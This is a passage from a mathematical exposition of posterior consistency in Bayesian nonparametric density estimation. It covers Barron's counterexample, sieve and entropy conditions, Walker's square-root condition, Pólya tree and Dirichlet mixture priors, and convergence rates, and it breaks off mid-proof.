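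Next, Bariletto and Walker show that the wrong densities have to fit the data exponentially better than the truth does. Consider the densities at Hellinger distance H or more from f0 whose likelihood ratio is at most e^(αn). For these, R_n is at most e^(αn/2) √R_n, and the average of √R_n is at most (1 − H²/2)ⁿ. Under KL support the denominator of the posterior is not exponentially small, so the total posterior probability of these densities tends to 0 whenever

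e^(α/2) (1 − H²/2) < 1.

Wrong densities can therefore retain posterior mass only if their likelihood ratios are at least about (1 − H²/2)^(−2n). For H² = 0.586 this threshold is 2ⁿ. A jagged density attains this ratio when it tracks all the data, and can attain no larger one.

This part of the argument holds for any model. For a further result, Bariletto and Walker also assume that, for some β, the posterior probability of densities with R_n above e^(βn) tends to 0, which is the case if f/f0 is bounded over the whole model. Under this assumption, Hellinger inconsistency with KL support implies that there is a rate γ > 0 such that, with positive probability, the densities whose likelihood ratio is close to e^(γn) have prior probability close to e^(−γn) for infinitely many n. In Barron's example, γ is ln 2. At n = 100, the jagged densities that fit the data have a likelihood ratio of 1.3 ×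 10³⁰ and a combined prior probability of at least 4.2 × 10⁻³³, and the product is the 0.0053 found earlier.

Bariletto and Walker conclude that failure requires "precise knowledge" of the unknown true distribution, because the likelihood ratio is defined relative to f0. They also argue that commonly used priors could not satisfy such an exact relation, because the relevant sets of densities depend on the data and are very thin. They infer that people with realistic problems should not worry about the failure.

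The match between prior probability and likelihood ratio is less remarkable than it looks, because the upper bound on the prior probability holds for every prior. Under f0 the average of R_n is 1, so by Markov's inequality its integral over the prior is almost never exponentially large. The prior probability of densities with R_n near e^(γn) therefore cannot be much larger than e^(−γn). The condition only adds that this probability must not be exponentially smaller than that. Any prior whose jagged densities average back to the truth satisfies the condition, without being tuned to the exponent.

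### The cosine family

A family with only one parameter allows a clearer test of how much knowledge a failure requires. Bariletto, Flores and Walker (2025), in *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability*, studied the densities

f_θ(x) = (1 + cos θx)/(1 + (sin θ)/θ), with x between 0 and 1 and θ ≥ 0.

At θ = 0 this is the uniform density. As θ grows, the waves get shorter and the cumulative distribution approaches that of the uniform, so the distributions converge weakly to the uniform. But H² from the uniform approaches 0.199 instead of 0.

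The maximum likelihood estimate of θ is inconsistent at every true value. For any set of observations, some enormous θ gives a density with a crest almost exactly at each one, so the likelihood is close to 2ⁿ. Such values of θ are rare. With ten observations, a given large θ has about one chance in ten million of having a crest within a tenth of a wavelength of every observation. They become rarer as data accumulate, and the estimate tends to infinity.

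The posterior, by contrast, is Hellinger consistent at every true θ above 0 if the prior gives positive probability to every interval of θ. By Schwartz's theorem, it concentrates in weak neighbourhoods of the truth, and densities in the family can converge weakly to f_θ only if their parameters converge to θ. Bariletto and colleagues call this property sequential identifiability. They prove that it can fail at a continuous density in a family of continuous densities only if the family contains densities that oscillate around that density more and more often. Mixtures of a fixed number of normal distributions cannot do this, so a prior on such mixtures gives a Hellinger consistent posterior wherever it has KL support.

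Sequential identifiability fails at the uniform in the cosine family, but the posterior is still consistent there if, for large θ, the prior density is at most a constant times θ^(−(1+α)) for some α above 0. Even a half-Cauchy prior, whose density falls like 1/θ², satisfies this mild condition. Bariletto and Walker wrote that they did not know how to build a prior with KL support for which consistency fails at the uniform. They conjectured that no reasonable prior, such as a continuous and eventually decreasing one, could make the oscillating densities average out to the truth.

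A prior with an extremely heavy tail can make the posterior inconsistent. Fix the observations and let θ range over values above e^(2n). Each factor 1 + cos θX_i has average 1, and over so wide a range the factors vary almost independently, so the average of R_n is close to 1. These values of θ therefore contribute roughly their prior probability. Suppose the prior probability that θ exceeds t is 1/ln ln(t + e^e). This prior has a continuous, decreasing density that is positive at 0, and it has KL support at the uniform. The values of θ above e^(2n) contribute about 1/ln(2n). For small θ, the KL divergence from the uniform is about θ⁴/360, so the densities near the truth contribute an amount that falls roughly like n^(−1/4). At n = 1,000 the two contributions are about 0.13 and 0.02. The second becomes negligible relative to the first as n grows, because a power of n eventually outgrows any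 power of ln n, so the posterior probability of every small Hellinger neighbourhood of the uniform tends to 0.

So the conjecture is false if "reasonable" means only continuous and decreasing. But nobody would choose this prior, since it gives probability 0.13 to values of θ above 10⁸⁶⁸. The example supports Bariletto and Walker's practical conclusion, but for a different reason. The prior is absurd because of its tail, which a statistician could notice without knowing anything about the true distribution.

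### Does failure require knowing the truth?

The cosine family was designed around one density, the uniform. The posterior would have been consistent at any θ above 0, and a designer who wanted it to fail could not have been sure that the truth would be uniform.

But Bariletto and colleagues also describe a family whose designer needs to know only the shape of the true density, not the density itself. They start with the uniform densities on [0, λ], for λ between 1 and 2, and add a cosine wave of frequency ω and small fixed height to each. Every uniform density is then a weak limit of oscillating densities as ω goes to infinity. If λ has an ordinary continuous prior and ω has the heavy-tailed prior above, the uncertainty about λ affects the oscillating densities and the nearly flat ones in the same way, so it cancels from the comparison. The posterior is then Hellinger inconsistent when the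 truth is uniform on [0, λ], whatever the value of λ. This does not contradict Doob's theorem, because the densities with ω exactly 0 have prior probability 0.

Bariletto and colleagues anticipate this kind of construction and respond that it requires a deliberate, adversarial expansion of the original model. This argument is convincing for models with a few parameters, since someone estimating λ has no reason to add arbitrarily fast waves. It is less convincing for nonparametric priors. Infinite mixtures of normal distributions, for example, can weakly approximate almost any distribution with very narrow components, so they contain densities that oscillate around nearly every candidate truth. Bariletto and colleagues acknowledge that sequential identifiability is not a tenable assumption for nonparametric models.

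The theorem about matched prior probabilities does not settle the nonparametric case either. It assumes that the relevant likelihood ratios are at most e^(βn), but a mixture with arbitrarily narrow components can have a far larger ratio. Bariletto and Walker acknowledge this restriction and answer that the posterior in Barron's example is inconsistent even though the ratios are bounded, so unbounded ratios are not the root of the problem. This is true of Barron's example but does not rule out other failures in models with unbounded ratios. Their claim that realistic priors are safe also depends on an informal argument about how people choose priors. That argument seems right for most models in use, but anyone using a nonparametric prior would do better to check how much probability it gives to very rough densities.

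### An ordinary prior that fails

If the prior lacks KL support, a failure is easy to produce. Linero (2026), in *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency*, describes a mistake he encountered while reviewing someone else's work. The analyst uses a Dirichlet prior for the distribution of continuous data. Its base measure represents a prior guess, and its concentration α sets how many observations the guess is worth. The analyst does not know what α should be and so gives it a prior, as is common in hierarchical models.

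A Dirichlet prior produces only discrete distributions, so the model predicts that some observations will be exactly equal. Continuous data contain no ties, which under the model is evidence that α is large, because a larger α makes ties rarer. The likelihood therefore keeps increasing with α, and only the tail of the prior on α limits how large α becomes in the posterior. If α grows in proportion to n, the guess never loses its influence.

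With an exponential prior on α whose density is proportional to e^(−cα), the ratio α/n converges to the solution t of

1/t − ln(1 + 1/t) = c.

The posterior then converges to a mixture that gives weight 1/(1 + t) to the truth and t/(1 + t) to the guess. If the prior mean of α is 1, t is about 0.47 and the guess gets 32 percent of the weight. If the prior mean is 10, t is about 1.94 and the guess gets 66 percent. With a half-Cauchy prior on α, the posterior converges to the guess alone. With a half-normal prior, the tail is light enough that α/n tends to 0, and the posterior is weakly consistent.

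This happens for every continuous truth other than the guess, so an analyst can choose a prior that fails this way without knowing the truth. The failure does not contradict Bariletto and Walker, whose results assume KL support. The failure in Linero's example is also more serious than Barron's in one respect. Barron's learner predicts the next observation almost perfectly, but Linero's stays wrong about ordinary probabilities, such as the chance that an observation falls below a threshold, however much data it sees.

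## 1999–2000: complexity conditions that guarantee Hellinger consistency

Barron's prior has KL support at the truth, but its posterior is not Hellinger consistent. A guarantee of consistency therefore needs a second condition that limits the prior probability of very rough densities. Barron and colleagues published such a condition in 1999, in the same paper as the counterexample. It allows the prior to cover infinitely many rough densities, but at each sample size nearly all of the prior probability must lie on a set of densities that is simple enough for that amount of data.

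### Upper brackets

Barron and colleagues measure the simplicity of a set by counting how many functions it takes to cover the set from above. An upper bracket for a density f is a function u with f ≤ u everywhere. For a set F of densities and a number δ > 0, let N(F, δ) be the smallest number of functions u₁, …, u_N such that

∫u_j ≤ 1 + δ for every j, and every f in F lies below at least one u_j.

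The bracketing entropy of F is ln N(F, δ).

In the simple case of a coin flip, the function with value 0.51 for heads and 0.50 for tails sums to 1.01 and lies above the distribution of every coin whose heads probability is between 0.50 and 0.51. Covering all coins takes 100 such functions, so with δ = 0.01 the bracketing entropy is ln 100, about 4.6.

The theorem is that the posterior is Hellinger consistent at f0 if

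- f0 is in the KL support of the prior; and
- for every ε > 0 there are sets of densities F₁, F₂, … and positive numbers c₁ and c₂ such that, for all large n, Π(densities outside F_n) ≤ c₁e^(−c₂n) and ln N(F_n, ε²/16) ≤ nε²/5.

The sequence of sets is called a sieve. Barron and colleagues suggest the constants 1/16 and 1/5 for convenience, but their theorem allows others. With ε = 0.1 and 10,000 observations, the entropy can be as large as 20, or about 485 million brackets. The set of all coins needs only 1,600 brackets at this ε, so it meets the entropy condition once there are about 3,700 observations.

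### The proof

The first step discards the densities outside the sieve. The average of R_n(f) under f0 is at most 1 for every f, so the integral of R_n over these densities has average at most c₁e^(−c₂n). By Markov's inequality and the Borel–Cantelli lemma, the integral eventually stays below e^(−c₂n/2). KL support ensures that the denominator of the posterior eventually exceeds e^(−c₂n/4), as in the proof of Schwartz's theorem. The posterior probability outside the sieve is then at most e^(−c₂n/4).

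The remaining part of F_n lies at Hellinger distance more than ε from f0. Let δ = ε²/16. Each density f in this part lies below one of N(F_n, δ) upper brackets u, so for any data, R_n(f) is at most the product of the ratios u(X_i)/f0(X_i). The integral of R_n over all these densities is therefore at most the largest of the N(F_n, δ) products.

Each bracket is itself far from f0. Where f ≤ u, (√u − √f)² is at most u − f, which gives H²(f, u) ≤ δ. By the triangle inequality, H(u, f0) is at least ε − √δ, or 3ε/4. Expanding the square in the definition of H then gives

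E₀√(u(X)/f0(X)) = ½(1 + ∫u − H²(u, f0)) ≤ 1 − ε²/4.

The square root of the product over n observations therefore has an average of at most e^(−nε²/4). With ε = 0.1 and n = 10,000, this bound is e^(−25). There are at most e^20 brackets, so the averages sum to less than 0.007.

In general, Markov's inequality shows that the probability that any of the products exceeds e^(−nε²/20) is at most

e^(nε²/5) × e^(nε²/40) × e^(−nε²/4) = e^(−nε²/40).

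These probabilities have a finite sum, so eventually all the products stay below e^(−nε²/20). The denominator eventually stays above e^(−nε²/40), so the posterior probability of the remaining densities is eventually at most the ratio of these bounds, e^(−nε²/40). Together with the first step, this proves the theorem.

Sieves also appear in maximum likelihood estimation, where the statistician searches for the best fit only inside F_n, so the estimate depends on the sieve. A Bayesian learner never uses the sieve. Barron and colleagues stress that it is only a tool for the proof, and the analyst can choose whichever sieve makes the conditions easiest to check.

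### Random histograms

Barron and colleagues apply the theorem to a prior over histograms on the unit interval. The prior probability of an index j is proportional to a^j, for some fixed a between 0 and 1. Given j, the histogram has N_j equal bins, where N_j is a power of two that grows like j/ln j, and the bin probabilities follow a Dirichlet distribution.

KL support holds at every f0 whose KL divergence from the uniform density is finite. Histograms can approximate any such f0 as closely as we like in KL divergence, and the Dirichlet distribution gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of each histogram's bin probabilities.

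For the sieve, let F_n contain all histograms with at most N_n bins. A histogram outside F_n has an index above n, and the prior probability of such an index is a^n. To bound the entropy, take a histogram with N bins and round each bin probability up to a multiple of δ/N. The rounding adds at most δ in total, so the result is a valid upper bracket. Counting the possible results gives

ln N(F_n, δ) ≤ N_n (1 + ln(1 + 1/δ)).

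With ε = 0.1, each bin adds 8.4 units of entropy and the theorem's limit is 0.002 units per observation, so the sieve can have at most about one bin per 4,200 observations. Since the number of bins, N_n, grows more slowly than any positive multiple of n, the condition eventually holds for every ε.

With this sieve and ε = 0.1, the entropy condition holds only once ln n reaches about 4,200. If the analyst instead picks a smaller sieve, such as the histograms with index up to n/1,000, the condition holds from about 70,000 observations. At that sample size, the prior probability outside the sieve is 2⁻⁷⁰ if a is one half.

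The paper incorrectly allows more bins, up to nε²/10, which leaves an entropy of only 2 per bin. The entropy for N bins is at least (N − 1) ln(1/δ), or 7.4 per bin when ε = 0.1, because the histograms that lie below a single bracket make up at most a fraction δ^(N−1) of all N-bin histograms by volume. The error doesn't matter for the histogram prior, because its number of bins grows more slowly than n.

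The prior works because it gives fine histograms very little probability. The prior probability of N bins falls roughly like a^(N ln N), whereas in Barron's counterexample the probability of level N falls only like 1/N². A geometric prior on the number of bins would also work, because it makes the probability of more than κn bins exponentially small for every κ > 0.

### Why Pólya trees seemed to need 8^k

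Barron and colleagues needed the growth a_k = 8^k for Pólya trees, whose intervals split in Beta(a_k, a_k) proportions, because of their sieve. The sieve consists of densities that are nearly constant on each of 2^k intervals, with 2^k proportional to n. The prior probability of all densities outside the sieve has to be exponentially small in n, and therefore in 2^k.

The probability that a split at level k differs from an even one by more than a relative amount g is roughly e^(−a_k g²), so a_k must grow at least as fast as 2^k even for a fixed g. Barron and colleagues also let g shrink like 2^(−k), which keeps the sum of the departures at all the finer levels small. The probability is then roughly e^(−2^k) when a_k is 8^k.

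It takes a very large sample to outweigh such a prior. A Beta(a, a) prior has the weight of 2a observations. With a_k = 8^k, the prior on how an interval of length 1/32 splits has the weight of 65,536 observations in that interval, which would require a sample of about 2 million if the data are uniform. For an interval of length 1/1,024, matching the prior's weight would require a sample of about 2 trillion. Beraha and Møller (2025), in *Sufficient digits and density estimation*, repeat the common judgement that exponential growth is too strong, because practitioners usually let a_k grow like k². With a_k = k², the prior for an interval of length 1/1,024 has the weight of only 200 observations in that interval.

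The practitioners' choice, a_k = k², fails the sieve condition and also falls outside Barron and colleagues' guarantee of KL support. That guarantee requires the sum of 1/√a_k to be finite, but for a_k = k² the sum is the harmonic series, which diverges. Later work replaced the entropy condition with one on square roots of prior probabilities, and it needs a_k to grow only slightly faster than k².

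### Balls instead of brackets

Ghosal, Ghosh and Ramamoorthi (1999), in *Posterior consistency of Dirichlet mixtures in density estimation*, used a similar theorem with a different way of counting. It covers the sieve with balls in the L1 distance, ∫|f − g|, which is twice the total variation. The L1 entropy J(F, δ) is the logarithm of the smallest number of balls of radius δ that cover F. In the form that Xing and Ranneby give, the theorem requires KL support and, for every ε > 0, a sieve whose complement has exponentially small prior probability and which satisfies

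J(F_n, δ) < nβ for some δ < ε/4 and β < ε²/8.

ε is the L1 radius of the neighbourhood of f0. L1 and Hellinger distance bound each other, so the conclusion is again Hellinger consistency.

Unlike a bracket, a ball does not bound the likelihood of its members, so the proof returns to Schwartz's tests. For a ball with centre g, let B be the region where g exceeds f0. Every density in the ball that is at least ε from f0 gives B a probability more than ε/4 higher than f0 does. The test for this ball rejects f0 if the share of observations in B exceeds its expected value under f0 by slightly more than ε/4. By Hoeffding's inequality, a false rejection has probability below e^(−nε²/8), which still tends to zero when multiplied by the number of balls, e^(nβ).

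Choi and Ramamoorthi show that the bracketing condition implies the L1 condition. A density f below a bracket u is within δ of u, and u is within δ of u rescaled to integrate to 1, so all densities below u lie in a ball of radius 2δ. The converse fails for some sets, such as the set of all densities that equal 0.999 on the unit interval plus a spike that adds probability 0.001 on an interval of any width. One ball of radius 0.002 around the uniform density covers this set. But a bracket that integrates to 1.01 has room for at most 11 separate spikes, and since the spikes can be arbitrarily narrow, no finite number of brackets is enough.

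### Dirichlet mixtures of normal densities

A Dirichlet prior produces only discrete distributions, so, as Ghosal and van der Vaart note, it cannot serve directly as a prior on densities. The usual remedy is to replace each point mass with a normal density centered at the same point and weighted by that mass. A draw then has the form f(x) = w₁φ_σ(x − θ₁) + w₂φ_σ(x − θ₂) + …, where φ_σ is the normal density with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and σ has its own prior. Statisticians had been computing with this prior for some years, but whether it was consistent remained an open question until Ghosal, Ghosh and Ramamoorthi showed that it was.

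The L1 condition is harder to satisfy when the normal densities in a mixture have a small standard deviation σ. Two normal densities with standard deviation σ whose means are δσ apart differ by at most 0.8δ in L1 distance, so moving every mean to the nearest point of a grid with spacing δσ changes the mixture little. If the means lie between −A and A, the grid has about 2A/(δσ) points, and each point adds a fixed amount of entropy, as a histogram bin does. The entropy is therefore proportional to A/σ.

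Suppose the means come from a normal base measure and σ² has an inverse-gamma prior, a common choice. Let A grow like √n and let the smallest σ in the sieve shrink like 1/√n. The prior probability that a mixture puts more than a small share of its weight beyond A is exponentially small in n, because a normal tail falls like e^(−A²/2). The same is true of the prior probability of a smaller σ, because the inverse-gamma density contains a factor e^(−b/σ²). The ratio A/σ grows like n, and we can make the constant multiplying n as small as we like by choosing a small constant in A. Very large values of σ add only a logarithmic term. The sieve condition therefore holds for any f0, so f0 matters only for KL support.

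A uniform prior on σ between 0 and 1 fails this check because it gives σ < 1/√n a probability of 1/√n. The posterior may still be consistent, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

### How fast the posterior concentrates

Consistency concerns a neighbourhood of fixed size. Ghosal, Ghosh and van der Vaart, in *Convergence Rates of Posterior Distributions* (2000), let the neighbourhood shrink as data accumulate. Let ε_n tend to 0 slowly enough that nε_n² tends to infinity. For a set F, let D(ε, F) be the largest number of densities in F that are all at least ε apart in Hellinger distance, which is essentially the number of balls of radius ε that cover F. Their theorem requires a sieve F_n and a constant C > 0 with

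1. ln D(ε_n, F_n) ≤ nε_n²;
2. Π(densities outside F_n) ≤ e^(−(C+4)nε_n²);
3. Π(f : KL(f0, f) ≤ ε_n² and E₀[ln(f0/f)]² ≤ ε_n²) ≥ e^(−Cnε_n²).

Then, for a large enough constant M, the posterior probability of densities at Hellinger distance Mε_n or more from f0 tends to 0 in probability. Ghosal, Ghosh and van der Vaart also prove convergence with probability 1 under stronger conditions.

The first condition guarantees that suitable tests exist. There are at most about e^(nε_n²) balls to test against, and when M is large, each test's error rate is small enough that the total over all the balls is still small. The second condition allows the complement of the sieve to be ignored, as before.

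The third condition replaces KL support. The old bound, that the denominator eventually exceeds e^(−cn) for every c > 0, is too weak because the numerator now shrinks only like e^(−constant × nε_n²). The prior must therefore put at least a specified amount of probability near f0. For a density in the set, the log-likelihood ratio has mean at least −nε_n², and the bound on the squared logarithm keeps its standard deviation to at most √n ε_n. Since this is much smaller than nε_n², the likelihood ratio is rarely much below e^(−nε_n²).

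The conditions are compatible if the prior spreads its probability evenly. When about e^(nε_n²) balls cover the model, an even prior gives each ball a probability of about e^(−nε_n²), as the third condition requires. An uneven prior gives some balls less, and if the true distribution is in one of those balls, the theorem may give a slower rate or none.

### Smooth densities

The first condition also shows what rate to expect. Suppose the square root of the density has smoothness α on the unit interval. Roughly, α = 1 means that its slope is bounded, and α = 2 that its slope changes at a bounded rate. The entropy of such a class at scale ε grows like ε^(−1/α). Setting this equal to nε² and solving for ε gives

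ε_n = n^(−α/(2α+1)).

Ghosal and colleagues construct a prior that attains this rate. They take a finite set of brackets at each of a sequence of scales, rescale the upper ends into densities, and give the densities at each scale equal probability.

No prior can give a faster rate than n^(−α/(2α+1)) over the whole class, because no estimator can converge faster than that. A posterior that concentrates at some rate also yields an estimate that converges at that rate, namely the centre of the ball of radius ε_n with the largest posterior probability. If the ball of radius ε_n around f0 has posterior probability close to 1, the estimate's ball has at least as much, so the two overlap and the estimate is within 2ε_n of f0.

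Attaining the rate may require knowing α. Ghosal and colleagues study a prior on log-densities made of J polynomial pieces, which is a histogram in the simplest case. As J grows, the error in approximating f0 shrinks like J^(−α), but the error from noise grows like √(J/n). The two balance when J is about n^(1/(2α+1)). For histograms with α = 1 and a million observations, that is about 100 bins, fewer than the 239 or so that the consistency theorem allows when ε is 0.1.

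Dirichlet mixtures of normals can adapt to the smoothness of the true density f0 even when that smoothness is unknown. *Adaptive Convergence Rates of a Dirichlet Process Mixture of Multivariate Normals* (2011) applies a version of the three conditions to d-dimensional data. Up to logarithmic factors, the same prior gives a rate of n^(−1/2) when f0 is itself a normal mixture and n^(−2/(4+d)) when f0 is twice continuously differentiable and zero outside a bounded region.

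| True density | Rate, ignoring logarithms | Data needed to halve the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Normal mixture | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as much |
| Twice differentiable, one dimension | n^(−2/5) | 5.7 times |
| Bounded and decreasing, one dimension | n^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| Twice differentiable, ten dimensions | n^(−1/7) | 128 times |

### Checking the conditions in recent work

Authors still prove consistency and rates for new models by verifying these conditions. *Mirror Likelihood for Modeling Manifold Data with Application on Correlation Time Series* (2026) is an example. One lemma establishes KL support, and a second bounds both the prior probability outside an explicit sieve and the entropy of the sieve. The proof then covers the part of the sieve far from the true distribution with finitely many balls and combines the tests, one for each ball. Because the observations are independent but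 not identically distributed, the distance is an average of Hellinger distances over the observations.

Näf and Chérief-Abdellatif (2026), in *Asymptotics of Nonparametric Estimation under general non-monotone MAR missingness*, extend the rate theorem to records with missing entries. They assume that whether an entry is missing depends only on the observed entries, and that every record, whatever its values, has probability at least ρ of being complete. The entropy condition and the condition on the complement involve only the prior and the sieve, so results for complete data still apply. Condition 3 needs a new argument because missing entries can increase the average squared logarithm, though not the KL divergence. For densities of smoothness β in d dimensions, a Dirichlet mixture of normals attains the complete-data rate n^(−β/(2β+d)) up to logarithms. The bound on the distance gains a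 factor of 1/√ρ, so it doubles when ρ is one quarter.

Other proofs assume the conditions that are hardest to verify. *Bayesian low-rank latent-cluster regression for mixed health outcomes* (2026) states a rate of √(d_n ln n/n), where d_n measures the size of the model. Its proof shows that the prior gives positive probability to KL neighbourhoods of the truth, but it assumes the sieve, the entropy bound and the required amount of prior probability at radius ε_n. The proof therefore establishes the rate only for priors that satisfy this assumption.

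Beraha and Møller's proof of Hellinger consistency has a gap at the same point. Their prior draws a number K and then a histogram with 2^K bins, and their theorem assumes that the prior probability of K = k is below a constant times e^(−ck). To satisfy the entropy condition, the proof uses a sieve that goes up to a level k growing like ln n. The bound on the prior probability outside the sieve is then a constant times e^(−ck), which is only a power of 1/n, but the theorem they use requires this probability to be exponentially small in n.

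With ε = 0.1, a million observations allow about 239 bins, so k is 7, and with c = 1 the bound is of the order of e^(−7), or 0.0009. A thousand times more data raises k by only 10. A Poisson prior on K, which they give as an example, falls faster than e^(−ck) but still far too slowly. The theorem may still be true, since the posterior can be consistent when the sieve condition fails. The printed argument would work if the prior probability of K = k fell like e^(−c2^k), but that condition is unattractively severe, like the 8^k condition for Pólya trees.

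## 2001–2008: square-root conditions and weakened likelihoods

The sieve theorems of 1999 require the analyst to find a set of densities for every sample size and count how many balls or brackets cover it. The count doesn't depend on how the prior spreads its probability inside the set, so a million densities with a total probability of 10⁻⁹ add as much to it as a million with a total of one half. In 2004 Walker replaced the sieve and the count with a single sum over the prior. Walker and Hjort had already found in 2001 that KL support is enough for consistency if the likelihood is weakened, which changes the posterior itself.

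### A sum of square roots

Suppose we cut the space of densities into countably many pieces A₁, A₂, and so on, each small enough to fit in a Hellinger ball of radius δ. Walker's theorem is that the posterior is Hellinger consistent at f0 if f0 is in the KL support of the prior and, for every δ > 0, some division of this kind satisfies

√Π(A₁) + √Π(A₂) + √Π(A₃) + … < ∞.

The prior probabilities add up to 1, but their square roots can add up to infinity. The sum of the square roots is finite if the probability of piece k falls like 1/k³, but it diverges if the probability falls like 1/k², because the square roots then fall like 1/k.

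The proof follows each piece separately. Let L_n(A) be the integral of R_n over a piece A, so that L_0(A) = Π(A). A new observation multiplies every R_n(f) by f(X_{n+1})/f0(X_{n+1}), and integrating over A gives

L_{n+1}(A)/L_n(A) = q_A(X_{n+1})/f0(X_{n+1}),

where q_A is the current predictive density of a learner who is certain that the truth lies in A. The right-hand side has average 1 under f0, so L_n(A) does not shrink on average. Its square root does, because the average of √(q_A/f0) is 1 − H²(q_A, f0)/2.

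Now let the pieces divide up the densities more than ε from f0, and take δ = ε/4. Any two members of a piece are then within ε/2 of each other. Since H² is convex, q_A is also within ε/2 of every member, and so at least ε/2 from f0. Each step therefore multiplies the average of √L_n(A) by at most 1 − ε²/8, which gives

E₀√L_n(A) ≤ (1 − ε²/8)ⁿ √Π(A).

The posterior probability of A_j is L_n(A_j)/I_n, and a number between 0 and 1 is at most its square root. So the pieces' total posterior probability is at most the sum of the √L_n(A_j), divided by √I_n. By Markov's inequality and the Borel–Cantelli lemma, the sum eventually stays below e^(−nε²/16). KL support implies that √I_n eventually stays above e^(−nε²/32), so the posterior probability is eventually at most e^(−nε²/32).

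Walker's published proof applies the triangle inequality to H²/2, which does not satisfy it. Xing and Ranneby gave the argument using H instead, and the theorem still holds.

If the prior puts all its probability on a countable list of densities, Walker's condition is that the square roots of their prior probabilities have a finite sum. Doob's theorem already guarantees consistency when the true density is on the list, whatever the weights. Walker's condition is useful when the true density is not on the list but densities on the list come arbitrarily close to it in KL divergence, as in Barron's example.

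### Barron's prior and Pólya trees

In Barron's counterexample, the jagged densities at level N share a prior probability of 0.304/N². Walker pointed out that the square roots of these probabilities form a harmonic series, so their sum is infinite. The square-root condition fails by much more than this, because each level must be divided into many small pieces. Any two different densities at level 10 are at least 0.14 apart in Hellinger distance, so a ball of radius 0.05 holds at most one of the 9 × 10⁵⁸ densities there. Level 10 alone therefore adds more than 10²⁸ to the sum. At higher levels, a ball of fixed small radius holds an exponentially small share of the densities, so the contributions grow without limit.

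The theorem gives better results than the sieve condition for Pólya trees, where the proportions at level k have Beta(a_k, a_k) distributions. Walker cuts the range of each proportion into a central cell around one half and further cells towards 0 and 1, so that two proportions in the same cell at level k differ by a factor of at most e^(δ_k). If two densities share a cell at every split, H² between them is at most the sum of the δ_k. We must therefore be able to make this sum as small as we like.

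The proportions are independent, so the sum of square roots becomes a product with one factor for each split. Level k has 2^(k−1) factors, each exceeding 1 by an amount that falls roughly like e^(−a_kδ_k²/8). The product is finite if a_kδ_k² grows faster than k. Since the δ_k have a finite sum, they must shrink slightly faster than 1/k, so a_k must grow slightly faster than k³. Walker states the condition as a_k proportional to k^(3+q) for some q > 0.

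With a_k = k^3.1, the proportions at the tenth level have a standard deviation of 0.01, compared with 0.00001 under 8^k. For an interval of length 1/1,024, about 2.6 million uniform observations match the weight of the prior, compared with 2 trillion under 8^k. The usual choice in practice, k², still does not meet Walker's condition. Growth slightly faster than k² gives KL support, but Walker's calculation needs faster growth still.

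Walker also weakened the consistency condition for densities whose logarithm is a sum of cosine waves with independent normal coefficients. Let σ_j be the standard deviation of coefficient j. A finite sum of the σ_j guarantees that the prior produces densities, and the 1999 theorem also needed the sum of jσ_j to be finite. Walker's condition holds when σ_j falls like j^(−1−q) for any q > 0, so it is only slightly stronger than requiring the sum of the σ_j to be finite.

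### Between counting and adding

The square root is not special. Xing and Ranneby (2008), in *Sufficient conditions for Bayesian consistency*, study the sum

Π(A₁)^α + Π(A₂)^α + …

for any power α from 0 to 1, and take the smallest value over all ways of covering a set with pieces of Hellinger radius δ. They call the logarithm of this value the Hausdorff α-entropy. With α = 0 every piece counts as 1, so the sum is the number of balls in the sieve theorems. With α = 1/2 it is Walker's sum. With α = 1 it is just the prior probability of the set, which is never above 1, so a condition with α = 1 would hold for every prior, including Barron's.

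Their theorem requires KL support. It also requires that for every ε there exist a power α below 1, a radius δ below ε(1 − α)/7 and a sieve that satisfy two conditions. The complement of the sieve must have exponentially small prior probability, and the α-entropy of the sieve must stay below βn for some β < ε²/4. The theorem reduces to Walker's theorem when the sieve contains every density, and to the entropy theorem, up to constants, when α = 0.

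The proof fails for α close to 1, where it needs a β smaller than ε²/4, but the result still holds because any constant β will do. At sample size n, the analyst can use the sieve meant for n/1,000 observations, which divides the entropy bound by 1,000 and leaves the prior probability outside the sieve exponentially small. The same argument shows that their condition for mixtures of normal densities, which lets the sieve's ratio A/σ grow like any multiple of n, does not improve on that of Ghosal, Ghosh and Ramamoorthi. They had required an arbitrarily small multiple, which is equivalent.

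Higher powers do help with other priors. Suppose the jagged densities at level N in Barron's prior shared a probability proportional to 2^(−N²). There are about 4^(N²) of them, so with each density in its own piece, the square roots of their prior probabilities sum to about 2^(N²/2) at level N, and the total over all levels diverges. With α = 3/4, the sum at level N is at most about 2^(−N²/4), so the total is finite and the posterior is consistent at the uniform density.

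Xing and Ranneby apply this to Bernstein polynomial priors, which draw a random order j and then a mixture of j beta densities. Walker's sum is finite if the prior probability of order j falls faster than e^(−cj) for every c > 0. With α close to 1, it is enough for the probability to fall as fast as e^(−cj) for some c > 0. Xing's *Convergence rates of nonparametric posterior distributions* (2008) replaces the ball count in the rate theorem of Ghosal, Ghosh and van der Vaart with the α-entropy. For Bernstein polynomials, the rate is then limited only by the prior probability near the truth, not by the complexity of the model, and is (ln n/n)^(1/3).

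### When convergence is exponential

In all these theorems, the posterior probability of the wrong densities falls exponentially. In a separate 2008 paper, Xing and Ranneby found conditions that are both necessary and sufficient for this. Given KL support, the posterior probability of a set A falls exponentially with probability 1 exactly when there are sets of unusual data D₁, D₂, … with two properties. First, with probability 1, data from f0 fall in D_n for only finitely many n. Second, a learner who starts out certain that the truth lies in A gives exponentially small probability to data outside D_n.

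If the posterior does converge exponentially, the data sets that leave A with too much posterior probability can serve as D_n. Barron's 1988 criterion is equivalent, because a test can reject f0 exactly when the data fall in D_n. Taking D_n to be empty gives a simpler sufficient condition, that the average of L_n(A)^α under f0 is exponentially small for some α between 0 and 1. Xing and Ranneby derive Walker's theorem and the L1-entropy theorem from this condition in a few lines each.

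But consistency does not require exponential convergence. One example is Barron's prior with a uniform distribution on the normal mean √(2θ). With this prior, the smooth half's contribution typically falls only like 1/√n and the jagged half's like 1/n. The posterior probability of the jagged half is then roughly between 1/√n and 2/√n, or 1 to 2 percent after 10,000 observations. It tends to 0, so the posterior is Hellinger consistent, but no sieve or square-root condition can hold for this prior, because each would imply exponential convergence.

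### Raising the likelihood to a power

Walker and Hjort kept the prior unchanged and weakened the likelihood. Their power posterior gives each density f a weight proportional to R_n(f)^η Π(df), where the power η, also called the learning rate, lies between 0 and 1. With η = 1 this is Bayes' theorem, and with η = 0 the data have no effect.

For η = 1/2, KL support alone gives Hellinger consistency, and the proof is short. Let A be the set of densities more than ε from f0. By the exact formula for the average of √R_n(f),

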